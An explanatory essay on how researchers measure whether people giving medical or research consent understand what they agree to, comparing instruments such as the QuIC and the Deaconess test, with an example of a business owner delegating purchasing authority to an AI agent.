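# Measuring whether people who consent grasp the consequences: medical consent tests and delegation to AI

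## What informed consent is meant to secure, and four things a test of it might measure

Informed consent is agreement to medical treatment, or to taking part in research, by a person who is able to decide, knows what the agreement involves and acts freely. Without it, most substantial interventions on an adult's body are impermissible, even those that every doctor involved would recommend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how, during the twentieth century, this doctrine replaced an older ethos of trusting the doctor's judgement. In research, the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made the subject's voluntary consent essential.

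Philosophers disagree about why informed consent is required. One view is that it protects patients, who usually know their own good better than a doctor does and care about it more. This does not explain why a hospital must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion when the patient may die as a result. Autonomy, meaning a person's government of their own life, seems to fit that case better and has been the predominant justification since the 1970s. Others see consent mainly as a barrier against deceit, coercion and assault. The last two views differ when a doctor has explained everything honestly but the patient has still misunderstood, because nobody has deceived the patient, yet it is hard to call the choice autonomous. Philosophers therefore dispute how much a person must understand for consent to count, and a test alone cannot settle this.

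### The elements of consent, and why understanding needs a test

Lists of the elements of valid consent vary in length, and the five-element list in *Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* is more useful here than a shorter one. Capacity is the ability to make the decision in question. Disclosure means telling the person about the nature, purpose, risks and possible benefits of what is proposed, and about the alternatives. Understanding means taking that information in. Voluntariness is freedom from coercion and similar pressure. Finally, the decision is the act by which the person gives permission.

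Most of these either leave evidence that others can check or are presumed by default. Anyone can check disclosure against the consent form or a recording of the conversation, and a signature records permission. Doctors presume that adults have capacity and assess it explicitly only when they have a reason for doubt (Appelbaum, 2007, *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*). Voluntariness is harder to check, since a patient may agree to join a study out of an unspoken fear that refusal would affect their care, but it depends largely on what other people did or offered.

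A signature on a consent form is not evidence that the participant understood it, since people can sign without following any of it. Researchers can't infer understanding from clear disclosure either. Many participants who receive the information in plain terms still miss that a placebo-controlled trial may not give them the treatment under study, or that the trial exists to produce knowledge and not necessarily to help them. In a related error, which bioethicists call the therapeutic misconception, a participant believes that the study was designed around their own medical benefit.

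The US Department of Health and Human Services' *The Belmont Report*, a statement of research ethics written by a US commission in the late 1970s, makes investigators responsible for checking that subjects have understood the information. It says this duty grows with the seriousness of the risks, and it suggests oral or written tests of comprehension in some cases. It does not specify what questions such a test should include.

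### One fact, tested in different ways

In a randomised trial, a computer assigns each participant a treatment by chance, and neither the participant nor the doctor chooses it. Suppose a woman with high blood pressure joins a trial comparing a new drug with an old one. Whether she counts as knowing that chance will decide her treatment depends a good deal on how a researcher asks her.

The easiest question gives her three answers to choose from: her doctor will choose the drug, she will choose it, or chance will. If she picks the third, she has shown recognition, which is picking the right answer when it is in view. She could do that by remembering the word "chance" from the form, by ruling out the other two answers, or by guessing blindly, which works one time in three.

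If she is asked how her drug in the trial will be chosen and is given no answer options, she needs recall, the ability to produce a disclosed fact from memory. This is harder than choosing from options, but she can still repeat a phrase as short as "by chance" without attaching much meaning to it.

Understanding is knowing what the information means. To test it, the researcher could ask her to explain the procedure in her own words, or ask whether her doctor could put her in the new-drug group if the doctor thought it would suit her better. If she has understood, she will answer that the doctor's opinion does not affect which group she is put in.

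She can get all of this right and still believe that her doctor has quietly made sure she will receive the new drug. She then lacks appreciation, which means seeing that the information applies to her and what it implies for her situation. Asking her which drug she expects to get, and why, might reveal this.

These are not successive steps, because a person can also understand a fact and later fail to recall it. Bossert and Strech (2017), in *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving 'understanding' in informed consent*, separate understanding from memory. In their account, a reader first understands a fact, thereby gains knowledge of it, and may or may not be able to recall it later. A participant who cannot describe random assignment three months after signing may have understood it well at the time.

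Studies of consent do not keep to these distinctions. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 studies and found that researchers used "understanding" for anything from factual recall to appreciation, reasoning and even voluntariness. The label "recall" is also unreliable. *Evaluation of the quality of informed consent in a vaccine field trial* (Minnies, Hawkridge and colleagues, 2008) describes a questionnaire given to 192 South African mothers within an hour after they agreed to let researchers take blood from their babies for a tuberculosis study. In the "recall" section, the mothers chose one of three answers, which is recognition in the sense above. In a separate "understanding" section, they judged statements as true or false.

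The answers about one point, that the babies stood to gain no treatment from the study, varied widely with the wording:

- 37% chose "There are no immediate benefits" from the three options.
- 52% rejected the statement that they had enrolled because their child might get better treatment.
- 73% agreed that they had enrolled even though the baby would receive no extra treatment.

These items are not strictly equivalent, and the last one encourages a yes answer. Still, it would be hard to give a single figure for how many of these mothers "knew" the fact.

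A more recent study included questions about general facts and a question about how they applied to the respondent. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025), Chan, Silberman and colleagues gave 175 patients and caregivers at a Toronto children's hospital information about a patient registry, by video or on paper, then asked them 12 true-or-false questions. Respondents answered about 90% of the 11 factual questions correctly. The twelfth question asked whether they were themselves eligible to join, which required them to compare the registry's entry rules with their own situation. About 35% of each group answered it correctly.

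The gap is striking, but it rests on one question. Respondents did worse on that question than if they had guessed, which would have produced about half right answers, so many of them probably shared a wrong belief. They may have assumed that anyone a researcher approaches in a clinic must qualify. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the video and the form may both have failed to convey the eligibility rules, or that questions requiring an inference may be harder.

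Researchers also often measure a fifth thing, how well people think they have understood. Bossert and Strech call this subjective understanding. Measuring it helps the writers of consent forms find the passages that readers struggle with, but it is a poor substitute for the other measures. Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, had 275 Romanian adults read a consent scenario for a diagnostic procedure, rate their own understanding and take an eight-question multiple-choice quiz. The average self-rating was 4.22 out of 5 and the average quiz score was 6.81 out of 8, so as a group the respondents looked both confident and correct. But individuals' self-ratings matched their quiz scores only loosely, with a correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked everyone identically. Scores on both measures clustered near the maximum, which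 tends to lower a correlation, and none of the respondents faced a real procedure. Even so, a patient's confidence that they understand is limited evidence that they do.

### The four abilities in capacity assessment

The terms "understanding" and "appreciation" have fairly settled definitions in a neighbouring field, the assessment of whether a patient has the capacity to decide. An early statement of the standard model, *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), names four abilities. Understanding is the ability to take in the basic meaning of the information the doctor gives. Appreciation is the ability to acknowledge one's own condition and the likely consequences of the options for oneself. Reasoning is the ability to compare the options and their consequences in a logically consistent way. Expressing a choice is the ability to state a decision and keep to it long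 enough for others to act on it.

Appelbaum applies the four criteria to a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous foot. She refuses amputation because she feels she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor has noticed growing confusion and signs of depression. The doctor could ask her to repeat the surgeon's proposal in her own words (understanding), describe what she believes will happen without the operation (appreciation), explain why refusal is the better option for her (reasoning), and state what she has decided (choice). The reasoning criterion concerns how she reaches her decision, so it does not count against her that most people would choose differently. Appelbaum would treat her as competent if she does well on all four, and in particular sees that she will probably die without the operation, but he would ask for a relatively high level of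 performance because so much is at stake.

The word "understanding" can cause confusion because it has a technical sense in this model. Kim, in *Research Involving Adults With Impaired Decision-Making Capacity*, notes that it covers only factual comprehension, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. In lists of the elements of consent, however, "understanding" often includes seeing how the information applies to oneself. A patient can therefore meet a capacity assessor's definition of understanding but not an ethicist's.

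Instruments also differ in what they measure as "appreciation". Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of decisional capacity*, reviewed 23 instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment and found two main ways of measuring it. Some instruments check whether patients acknowledge that they are ill and that treatment is available. Others check whether patients can anticipate what may follow from their decision, and several do both. A high appreciation score on an instrument that checks only acknowledgement is not evidence that the patient has thought about consequences.

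Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, describe the model as dominant in the United States and report the criticism that it is "too cognitive" because it leaves out emotions and values.

### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if the same person gets a similar result on a second occasion, or if two assessors who watch the same interview score it alike. A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a quiz on the spelling of drug names might rank patients in the same order every week without measuring whether they understand their treatment.

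For agreement between assessors, researchers often use a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement that luck alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two doctors each judge half of the same patients capable, they would agree on half the cases by chance. If they agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.5. Appelbaum cites a study in which five physicians watched videotaped capacity assessments and reached a kappa of 0.14. When researchers gave physicians specific legal standards to apply, kappa rose to 0.46, which still leaves plenty of disagreement.

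Some of the remaining disagreement between assessors comes from the final verdict rather than from measuring each ability. Kim reports that assessors can score the separate abilities reliably but agree less well when they use those scores to decide whether a person can consent. In one study, 52 psychiatrists watched the same video of a man with Alzheimer's disease, whom the researchers had picked as a borderline but not unusual case. Of the psychiatrists, 40% judged him incapable of consenting to a drug trial and 60% capable.

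Validity is harder to establish because the test must be compared with something trustworthy, and there is no agreed standard for capacity. Kupsch and colleagues found that developers often compared their instruments with expert judgement or with established tests such as the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short screen for cognitive impairment that is not suited to assessing capacity. Expert judgement is also unreliable, as the 52 psychiatrists show. Consent questionnaires have a similar problem. Faisal and colleagues found only 16 tools with any evidence on both reliability and validity, and the evidence for the most widely used, the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, was weak.

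Validity also depends on the claim a score is used to support. Multiple-choice items may be a valid measure of recognition, but it is invalid to interpret the same score as a measure of appreciation.

### A wholesale firm and its AI agent

People also give permission outside medicine. One growing case is delegation to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. Delegation here means giving the agent authority to act or decide, and the person who delegates is the principal.

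Suppose the owner of a small wholesale firm lets an AI agent reorder stock, renew supplier contracts and answer customers. The agent may spend up to 2,000 euros in the first month. The limit rises by 15% after each month in which nobody reports an error, and otherwise stays the same. The owner may withdraw the agent's authority at any time. The employee who used to do this work leaves after six months.

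The owner could score full marks on a quiz about these terms without understanding their consequences. The 15% applies to the current limit, not the original one, so the growth compounds. After twelve months without a reported error, the limit is 2,000 × 1.15¹², or about 10,700 euros. An owner who assumes it rises by a steady 300 euros a month would expect 5,600. After two years without a reported error, the limit is about 57,000 euros, while that owner would expect 9,200.

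The condition for each rise in the limit is also easy to misread, because it counts only the errors that someone reports. If the agent renews a contract on bad terms and nobody notices, the limit goes up just as it would after a faultless month. For the first six months, the person most likely to notice is the employee who knows the work. After that, the firm will be checking least, so reports will probably become rarer even if the agent performs no better, and the limit will probably climb most steadily.

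The owner also has the right to withdraw. In the first month, using it is easy because the employee can take the work back. The owner has the same right in the ninth month, but using it is now slow and expensive because the employee has gone, perhaps nobody else knows the suppliers, and the contracts that the agent renewed may still bind the firm.

The owner can see all of this, and no single term is difficult. Putting the terms together is harder and requires a grasp of consequences, which is the ability to work out what a decision will probably lead to in one's own case, including when conditions change. An owner with this ability could explain, for instance, what would be different if the employee left in the third month instead of the sixth.

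## Questionnaires and quizzes that score knowledge of what was disclosed

Researchers who test consent usually score how well a person knows the facts that the consent form or the doctor disclosed, which is simpler than measuring whether the person grasps the consequences. Of the 148 studies that Faisal and colleagues reviewed, 29 used the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC), in its original or a modified form. Many others used quizzes that the researchers had written for a single study. The scoring rules determine how much a person can fail to know and still score well.

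### How the QuIC works

In 2001, Steven Joffe and colleagues at cancer hospitals in Boston published the QuIC, a questionnaire for patients who had just agreed to join a cancer trial. They drew its 13 topics from the US federal rules on what investigators must tell research subjects. The topics include the purpose of the research, its risks and the alternatives to taking part.

In Part A of the questionnaire, the patient marks each of 20 statements "agree", "unsure" or "disagree". For example, the patient should agree that "there may not be direct medical benefit to me" from taking part, and disagree that the treatment under study "has been proven to be the best treatment for my type of cancer". Panels of experts set the correct answers. In Part B, patients rate from 1 to 5 how well they understood 14 aspects of the trial, such as that their treatment involves research. *Patient reported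 measures of informed consent for clinical trials* (Gillies, Duthie and colleagues, 2018), a review of 14 such instruments, reports that patients need about seven minutes for both parts.

In Part A, a correct answer earns 100 points, "unsure" earns 50 and a wrong answer earns 0. The researcher first averages the points within each domain and then averages the domains:

Part A score = (sum of the 13 domain averages) / 13

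Each domain therefore contributes at most 100/13, or about 7.7 points, however many statements it contains.

Suppose a patient answers everything correctly in ten of the 13 domains but is wrong about the other three: whether the trial adds risks, whether it will benefit the patient personally, and what the alternatives are. The score is 1,000/13, or about 77 out of 100. If the patient is merely unsure about those three, the score is 1,150/13, or about 88. Most people would consider 88 a good score, even though this patient does not know three of the things that matter most to the decision.

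The half marks for "unsure" make some sense, since a patient who knows that they don't know something can ask about it, while a patient with a false belief has no reason to. But they also make middling scores hard to interpret. A patient who ticks "unsure" on all twenty questions scores 50, and so does a patient who is right about half of each domain and wrong about the rest.

Later users have changed the formula. Fons-Martinez, Murciano-Gamborino and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Informed Consent/Assent in Clinical Trials Among Pregnant Women, Minors, and Adults*, adapted the QuIC for mock vaccine trials in Spain, the United Kingdom and Romania. They kept the 100, 50 and 0 points for adults and pregnant women but averaged over all 22 questions, so a topic with more questions counts for more. They labelled comprehension low for scores below 70, moderate from 70 to 80, adequate from 80 to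 90, and high at 90 or more. The patient in the example would be rated moderate if wrong about risk, benefit and alternatives, and adequate if unsure about all three.

The 825 adults in that study averaged 84.8 and the 312 pregnant women averaged 82.2. These scores are high, but respondents could keep the consent materials open in another browser tab while they answered. An open-book score is good evidence that people can find the facts in the materials, but weaker evidence that they had those facts in mind when deciding. Nobody in the study was deciding about a real trial.

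### What the first cancer patients knew

To validate the QuIC, its developers sent it to 287 patients who had recently joined cancer trials at three Boston hospitals, and 207 replied. Respondents typically completed it about two weeks after consenting.

The unadjusted mean for Part A was 79.7, which combined facts that nearly everyone knew with others that most patients did not. Of 204 patients, 202 knew they could have declined to take part, but only 37% rejected the statement that their trial carried no additional risks or discomforts compared with standard treatment, and only 30% rejected the statement that the treatment under study had been proven best. The statements that bear on the therapeutic misconception averaged 59.4, or 64.1 after the developers adjusted for negative wording. The adjustment is reasonable because some people tend to agree with whatever they read and so lose points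 wherever the correct answer is "disagree", but it left most of the shortfall in place.

The evidence on reliability is limited. The developers had 17 patients fill in the questionnaire twice and calculated an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everyone gets the same score both times. It was .66 for Part A and .77 for Part B. With so few patients, a correlation of .66 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly .26 to .87, so Part A could be quite stable or rather unstable.

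Some wrong answers also came from the wording. In trials that compared a new treatment with a standard one, 18 of 29 patients in the standard-treatment groups agreed that all the treatments in "my clinical trial" were standard, compared with 10 of 29 in the new-treatment groups. Many of the 18 were probably correctly describing their own treatment. The developers planned to reword the two statements that patients seemed to misread in this way.

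The developers also gave Part A to the clinicians who had obtained the patients' consent, and 61 replied. They averaged above 90, so they agreed with the expert panels about most statements. But only 46% of them agreed that the main reason for cancer trials is to improve the treatment of future patients, which the test counts as correct, compared with 75% of the patients. The developers concluded that many clinicians share the patients' misconception. That may be right, but people could also honestly disagree about the "main reason" for trials, in a way they couldn't about whether patients may withdraw. Four clinicians left several statements blank and commented that the answer depended on the context.

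The developers also acknowledged that nonrespondents tended to be sicker, and that more than 90% of respondents were white and nearly all spoke only English at home. They noted that because nobody had observed the consent conversations, a wrong answer could mean either that the doctor never mentioned the fact or that the patient had forgotten it.

The QuIC's most important limit is that it deliberately omits questions about the particular risks or procedures of a trial. Its developers wanted scores they could compare across trials, and their patients came from 73 different ones. A question about nerve damage, for example, would be relevant to only some of the drugs. As a result, a patient could score 100 without being able to name a single side effect.

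### Tests with answers in the patient's own words

The Deaconess Informed Consent Comprehension Test is a few years older than the QuIC. An investigator reads 14 open-ended questions aloud, such as "What is the purpose of the study?", and writes down the answers word for word. Each answer earns two points if it is correct, one if it is correct but incomplete, and none if it is wrong or missing, so the maximum is 28. The interview takes about seven minutes, no longer than the QuIC, but a scorer then has to judge every answer. If a participant says that the purpose is "to see if the drug works" when the trial compares two doses of it, the scorer must decide whether that deserves one point or two.

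Scorers can grade these tests fairly consistently. Miller, O'Donnell and colleagues (1996) gave the Deaconess Informed Consent Comprehension Test to 275 adults entering one of four trials. Two investigators separately scored the answers of 50 participants, and their agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The mean score was 20.4 out of 28, or 73%.

As evidence of validity, Miller and colleagues reported that people with higher scores also did better on standard tests of vocabulary (a correlation of 0.44) and reading (0.39). This evidence is ambiguous. A valid test should show such correlations, because people who read well should learn more from a consent form. But people with large vocabularies are also better at putting answers into words, which could raise their scores even if they understood no more than others. Open-ended questions always carry this risk, which is smaller when people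 only have to choose an answer.

In the Gambia, fewer than half of adults can read and the main local languages have no standard written form, so Afolabi, Bojang and colleagues (2014), in *Digitised audio questionnaire for assessment of informed consent comprehension*, recorded their consent questionnaire in Mandinka, Wolof and Fula. An interviewer played the questions on a laptop, and participants answered aloud or pointed to symbols such as a star, a moon or a fish. Many had never seen a multiple-choice question, so participants first practised on an easy one about the main ingredient of a local groundnut soup.

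The result is the Digitised Informed Consent Comprehension Questionnaire. Its final version has 26 questions:

- Seven are yes-or-no questions and six have one correct answer out of four. In both cases a correct answer earns 3 points.
- Four have more than one correct answer. A complete answer earns 4 points and a partial one 2.
- Nine are open-ended. A complete answer earns 5 points and a partial one 3.

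On every question, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores 1. The maximum works out to 100 points, including 45 from the nine open-ended questions. A participant who answers "I don't know" to every question scores 26, compared with 50 on the QuIC, so the two scales are not interchangeable even though both have a maximum of 100.

Some questions come in pairs. Participants first report whether someone has told them whom to contact about the study, and later they have to name that person. The second question is a useful check on the first. The QuIC has nothing similar. For example, patients mark whether they agree that someone told them how long the trial lasts, but they never have to state the length.

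Afolabi and colleagues total the closed-ended questions into a "recall" score and the open-ended ones into an "understanding" score. The later trial reported in *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* kept this division. But the format of a question doesn't determine what it measures. The "understanding" questions include the name of the contact person and the number of study visits, which a participant can answer from memory alone. They also include the difference between taking part in a study and going to hospital, which is much closer to understanding in the ordinary sense. The "understanding" score alone doesn't show which of these a participant got right.

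The questionnaire has better evidence of reliability than the QuIC. When 126 participants took it again about a week later, the intraclass correlation was 0.94. However, the first author scored every answer, so the study didn't test whether two scorers would agree. The evidence of validity is modest. Scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with those on an existing four-question measure of understanding. Afolabi and colleagues also cite differences between urban and rural participants as evidence of validity. But the two groups belonged to different trials, one of a vaccine for infants and one of an insecticide sprayed inside houses, and one trial may have been easier to explain.

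*An adapted instrument to assess informed consent comprehension among youth and parents* (Afolabi, Rennie and colleagues, 2018) describes a questionnaire adapted for Kenya and given to 235 adolescents, young adults and parents in a study that involved HIV testing. More than 90% of the adolescents knew whether they would receive a T-shirt. But on each of the seven open-ended questions, fewer than 20% of at least one of the three groups gave an acceptable answer. Among the young adults, 89% chose the correct purpose of the study from a list, but only 13% could state it in their own words.

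It is hard to say how much of this was ignorance. Participants found it difficult and off-putting to write out their answers or dictate them to staff, and more than half of the parents had signed a form their child brought home, without meeting anyone from the study. The researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, though they acknowledged that open-ended ones are in principle the better test, since people can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question.

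### Quizzes written for a single study

Many research teams write their own questions instead of using these instruments. The quizzes about the South African tuberculosis study and the Toronto patient registry, for instance, each used statements and options that fitted only one study. Rounsaville, Hunkele and colleagues, in *Making Consent More Informed*, gave a multiple-choice test to young adults whom courts had referred to a trial of treatment for marijuana dependence.

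Unlike the QuIC, such a quiz can cover the actual risks and procedures of the study. However, a score of 80% in one study is not comparable with 80% in another, because a writer can make a true-or-false statement as easy or as hard as they like. Few teams check their questions before relying on them, though some borrow from earlier work. *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures* adapted a true-or-false quiz from a vaccine trial in Bangkok for a mock HIV-prevention trial in Tanzania, then built an open-ended checklist and a self-rating around the same points to compare the three directly.

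| Instrument | How people answer | Average time | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuIC, Part A | Agree, unsure or disagree with 20 statements | 7 minutes, including Part B | 100, 50 or 0 per statement, averaged over 13 domains |
| Deaconess test | In their own words, to 14 spoken questions | 7 minutes | 2, 1 or 0 per answer, up to 28 |
| Digitised questionnaire | Aloud or by pointing, to 17 closed-ended and 9 open-ended questions | 22 minutes | Up to 3, 4 or 5 per answer, 100 in total |
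| Single-study quizzes | Usually true or false, or multiple choice | Varies | Usually one point per correct answer |

The instruments differ in format but cover similar ground. Gillies and colleagues sorted the 179 questions in their 14 instruments by what each one measured, and 87% concerned understanding or knowledge. Only 4% concerned appreciation and 3% reasoning, and all of these came from two instruments for assessing capacity. The reviewers also found that 62 questions, about a third, dealt with the consequences of taking part. But 51 of those concerned benefits, risks or confidentiality, and a person can usually answer such questions by repeating what the form says.

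### When researchers test, and how good the tests are

The timing of a test affects what its score means, but Faisal and colleagues found no standard timing. Some teams tested participants immediately after consent, some within days or weeks, and others after several months. More than 20 studies did not specify the timing. In 37 studies, researchers tested participants again later, in some cases after a year.

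A test given some time after consent measures memory as well as understanding. It can also make the consent process look more effective than it was, because people learn about a study by taking part in it. The Kenyan researchers tested participants just before the study procedures and again afterwards. The share of adolescents and young adults who knew that they would be told their HIV results rose from 91% to 100%, but they may have already received those results by the second test.

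Only twelve studies tested people before they consented. A test can protect the person who takes it only at this point, because the researcher can explain again whatever the person got wrong. Later tests can still help future participants, for instance by showing which paragraphs of a consent form need rewriting.

Most studies also test only people who said yes, so they miss any misunderstanding that led others to refuse. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, a Swedish study of patients whom doctors had invited to join a prostate cancer trial, also tested those who had declined, using a reworded version of the QuIC.

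Faisal and colleagues judged the quality of the instruments using COSMIN, a set of standards for health questionnaires. It covers stability over time, agreement between scorers, internal consistency (how strongly people's answers to different questions correlate), whether the questions address the right content, and whether scores relate to other measures as theory predicts.

The reviewers rated the evidence for the QuIC as low in their comparison of instruments but moderate in their conclusion. They credited its content because experts had checked its questions against the federal rules. The weaknesses they noted were the small retest, the limited evidence on internal consistency and the lack of a factor analysis, a statistical check on whether the questions group together as the design assumes. Their search ended in March 2023.

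A low rating of this kind means that few people have evaluated the QuIC, not that it has failed an evaluation. Internal consistency is also a questionable standard for it, because a patient who knows the purpose of a trial may not know who pays for treatment if something goes wrong. A checklist of separate facts could fairly measure knowledge of each one even if the answers were only weakly correlated.

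Other reviewers have judged the QuIC more favorably. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that two of them praised the QuIC's development and validation compared with other instruments. Gillies and colleagues found that it covered four of the five broad topics they identified, all except whether patients wrongly expect researchers to tailor the treatment to their needs. These judgments are compatible with the low rating, because an instrument can cover the right topics and still have little evidence that its scores are stable.

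Only the Digitised questionnaire, PIC and P-QIC reached the top rating, and researchers or observers, not patients, complete the last two. With PIC, a researcher uses a recording of the conversation between recruiter and patient to rate both the information given and the signs that the patient understood it, which takes about 56 minutes. With P-QIC, an observer rates how well the recruiter handled the conversation, including whether they greeted the participant and showed an interest in them. Its developer tested it on scripted videos with actors, so good evidence for P-QIC shows that observers can rate recruiters but reveals little about what patients know.

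Faisal and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer the QuIC because it is quick. That seems likely, since a busy clinic can fit in a seven-minute form far more easily than an hour with a transcript.

### Self-rated and tested understanding

Part B of the QuIC lets researchers compare what patients know with what they think they know. In the Boston survey, self-rated understanding averaged 87.8, compared with 79.7 for tested knowledge. Of the people who took the Deaconess test, 70% rated their understanding as thorough, and Miller and colleagues concluded that participants believed they understood more than their scores showed.

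The two scales have different units, so the eight-point gap in Boston does not measure how much patients overrated themselves. Part B converts a rating of 1 to 0 points, 3 to 50 and 5 to 100, so an average of 87.8 means that patients typically gave themselves about 4.5 out of 5. There is no set number of correct answers that corresponds to a 4.5. If the developers had chosen harder statements, the gap would have been wider even if patients had rated themselves the same.

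The correlation between the two scores is more informative because it does not depend on the units. It was 0.25 in Boston, so patients who felt well informed were only slightly more likely to be well informed. Their doctors' ratings of how well each patient understood the trial were also weakly related to the patients' scores.

The Romanian survey by Tănase and colleagues, where the correlation was 0.35, also shows why the units matter. On the QuIC's conversion, the average self-rating was about 80 out of 100, while the average quiz score was 85%. If anything, respondents as a group slightly underrated their understanding. Tănase and colleagues write that patients often overestimate how well they understand medical documents. Some of their respondents surely did, but others must have underestimated it, and the averages don't suggest that overconfidence was typical. Most respondents had a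 university education, and all had answered an online invitation, so hospital patients might well differ.

The survey also suggests that asking people about their background is a poor substitute for testing them. Respondents who said they were familiar with medical terms scored hardly any better than the rest, with a correlation of 0.06. The 23 who worked in healthcare scored slightly lower than the others, although the group is too small to show much.

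A single overall rating also can't show where the gaps are. The share of correct answers ranged from 95% on the easiest question to 65% on the hardest. Respondents did well on concrete matters such as the procedure's purpose and risks, but had more difficulty with what consenting implies and what would happen if they refused.

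## Why correct answers can fail to show understanding

A participant can do well on a consent quiz by guessing correctly, recognising words from the consent form or rehearsing the answers. Critics of quizzes often treat these as one problem, but they need different remedies, and the evidence is better for some than for others. Some of the evidence also counts against asking people to explain things in their own words, the method many critics prefer.

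### How much of a score is luck

Someone who knows none of the answers to a true-or-false quiz will still get about half of them right. Suppose a participant knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. If each question has m options, the expected score s is:

s = k + (1 − k) / m

Solving for k gives the share that the participant actually knew:

k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

This formula has the same form as kappa, because both subtract the result expected by chance. With two options it reduces to k = 2s − 1, so a score of 80% on a true-or-false quiz implies that the participant knew only 60% of the answers. Guesses are less likely to be correct when there are more options.

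| Options per question | Expected score from guessing alone | Share known if the score is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 33% | 70% |
| 4 | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | 20% | 75% |

In a review of nine studies of simplified documents for the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, the readability consultant Mark Hochhauser raised the problem of guessing. In one of the studies, researchers gave people either a standard or a simplified description of an HIV vaccine trial and asked them 20 questions with three options each. The average score was 70% with the standard version and 83% with the simplified one. After correction for guessing, the scores are 55% and about 75%, and the gap between them grows from 13 points to nearly 20. Guessing can therefore inflate the scores for both consent forms and hide part of the difference between them.

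The correction is useful for group averages but imprecise for one person. A participant who knows 12 answers out of 20 and flips a coin for the other eight will usually score somewhere between 14 and 18.

The formula also assumes that people who don't know an answer pick one at random, but often they don't, and it can't describe people who share a false belief. In the Toronto registry study by Chan and colleagues, about 35% of respondents correctly answered the question about their own eligibility. From this, the formula estimates that minus 30% of them knew the answer, which is impossible.

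People may also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads to them. The Tanzanian study *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures* shows how much this could matter. Eighty women went through the same mock consent process for a trial of a daily pill to prevent HIV, then took a test covering 39 points. Researchers randomly assigned 40 women to judge true-or-false statements and 40 to answer open-ended questions. The true-or-false group averaged 32.4 points (83%) and the open-ended group 23.8 (61%). Both groups rated the material about equally easy, so the test format probably caused most of the gap.

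If the women in the true-or-false group guessed at random when unsure, they knew about 66% of the points, and guessing explains most of the gap between the two formats. But 27 of the 39 statements were true, so a woman who agreed with every statement would have scored 69%. If unsure women always agreed, their average score implies that they knew only 45% of the points. The real figure could lie between the two, or outside that range if some women held false beliefs.

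The results on voluntariness fit the idea that some women simply agreed with the statements. It was the only topic on which the true-or-false group did no better than the open-ended group, and the only one where most of the statements were false. This is only weak evidence, because the topic had just three statements. Still, a quiz writer could easily use equal numbers of true and false statements.

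### Recognising the right words

Hochhauser's other objection is that a multiple-choice question contains its own answer, so it tests recognition rather than recall. He thought consent researchers seemed unaware of this distinction, although undergraduate psychology textbooks explain it. He is right that the format lets participants answer by recognition, but how much this helps them depends on how the researcher writes the question.

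Minnies and colleagues asked the South African mothers two kinds of closed-ended questions. In the "recall" section, the correct option exactly reflected the information in the consent document, so a mother could pick it because it sounded familiar. In the "understanding" section, she had to interpret statements, some of them about situations she might face. For example, she had to judge whether to contact the police, speak to the nurse at the clinic or go to a private doctor if her baby got a bruise from the blood test. Nearly nine in ten mothers rejected contacting the police, but only about two-thirds accepted speaking to the nurse.

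The recall and understanding scores had a correlation of only 0.37. Of the 29 mothers in the lower two of four bands for recall, 15 were in the top band for understanding. Mothers who had completed seventh grade had about five times the odds of a high recall score, but education did not predict the understanding score. Scores based on eight or nine questions depend a good deal on luck, which lowers any correlation between them, and the true-or-false questions were easier to guess. Even so, the results suggest that some mothers who did not recognise the document's wording could still apply what it meant. Closed-ended questions can test more than recognition if answering them requires applying a fact.

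Written questions can also make people look less informed than they are. Hochhauser notes that someone who reads poorly may understand the explanation but not the question. He suggests that reading questions aloud might give different results.

He is harsher about validity. Only two of his nine studies reported any evidence that their tests measured comprehension, and he says the others relied on "face validity", meaning that the test merely looks suitable. Chan and colleagues still relied on face validity when they asked 30 people who worked in research, half of them students or volunteers, whether the registry quiz accurately measured comprehension. 80% said it did. Their opinion may be right, but it isn't evidence that people with high scores understood the registry.

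Hochhauser goes too far in calling studies without evidence of validity "scientifically meaningless". If half the participants tell a researcher that their doctor will choose their treatment, the consent process has a problem, even if nobody has validated the questionnaire.

### Rehearsed answers

Some researchers use quizzes to teach as well as to test. In a method called corrected feedback, they tell participants which answers were wrong, give them the right ones, and may then repeat the test. Taub, Kline and Baker studied the method with older people in the early 1980s. Festinger and colleagues later used it with offenders in drug abuse research, and participants who received corrections remembered more of the consent information than those who did not. In a separate pilot study, Festinger and colleagues promised some participants money for each fact they could recall a week later, which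 also improved recall.

Money can't make a consent form clearer, so the payment study suggests that some participants who score badly gave the form little attention. A better incentive may help them more than a simpler form. But both of Festinger's studies measured recall, so they don't show whether participants could use the facts they remembered.

Correct answers are weakest as evidence of understanding when researchers repeat the same questions. Suppose a participant marks "your doctor will choose your drug" as true, and the researcher tells her that it is false. She can answer correctly on the next test just by remembering "false". A new question about the same fact would be a better check.

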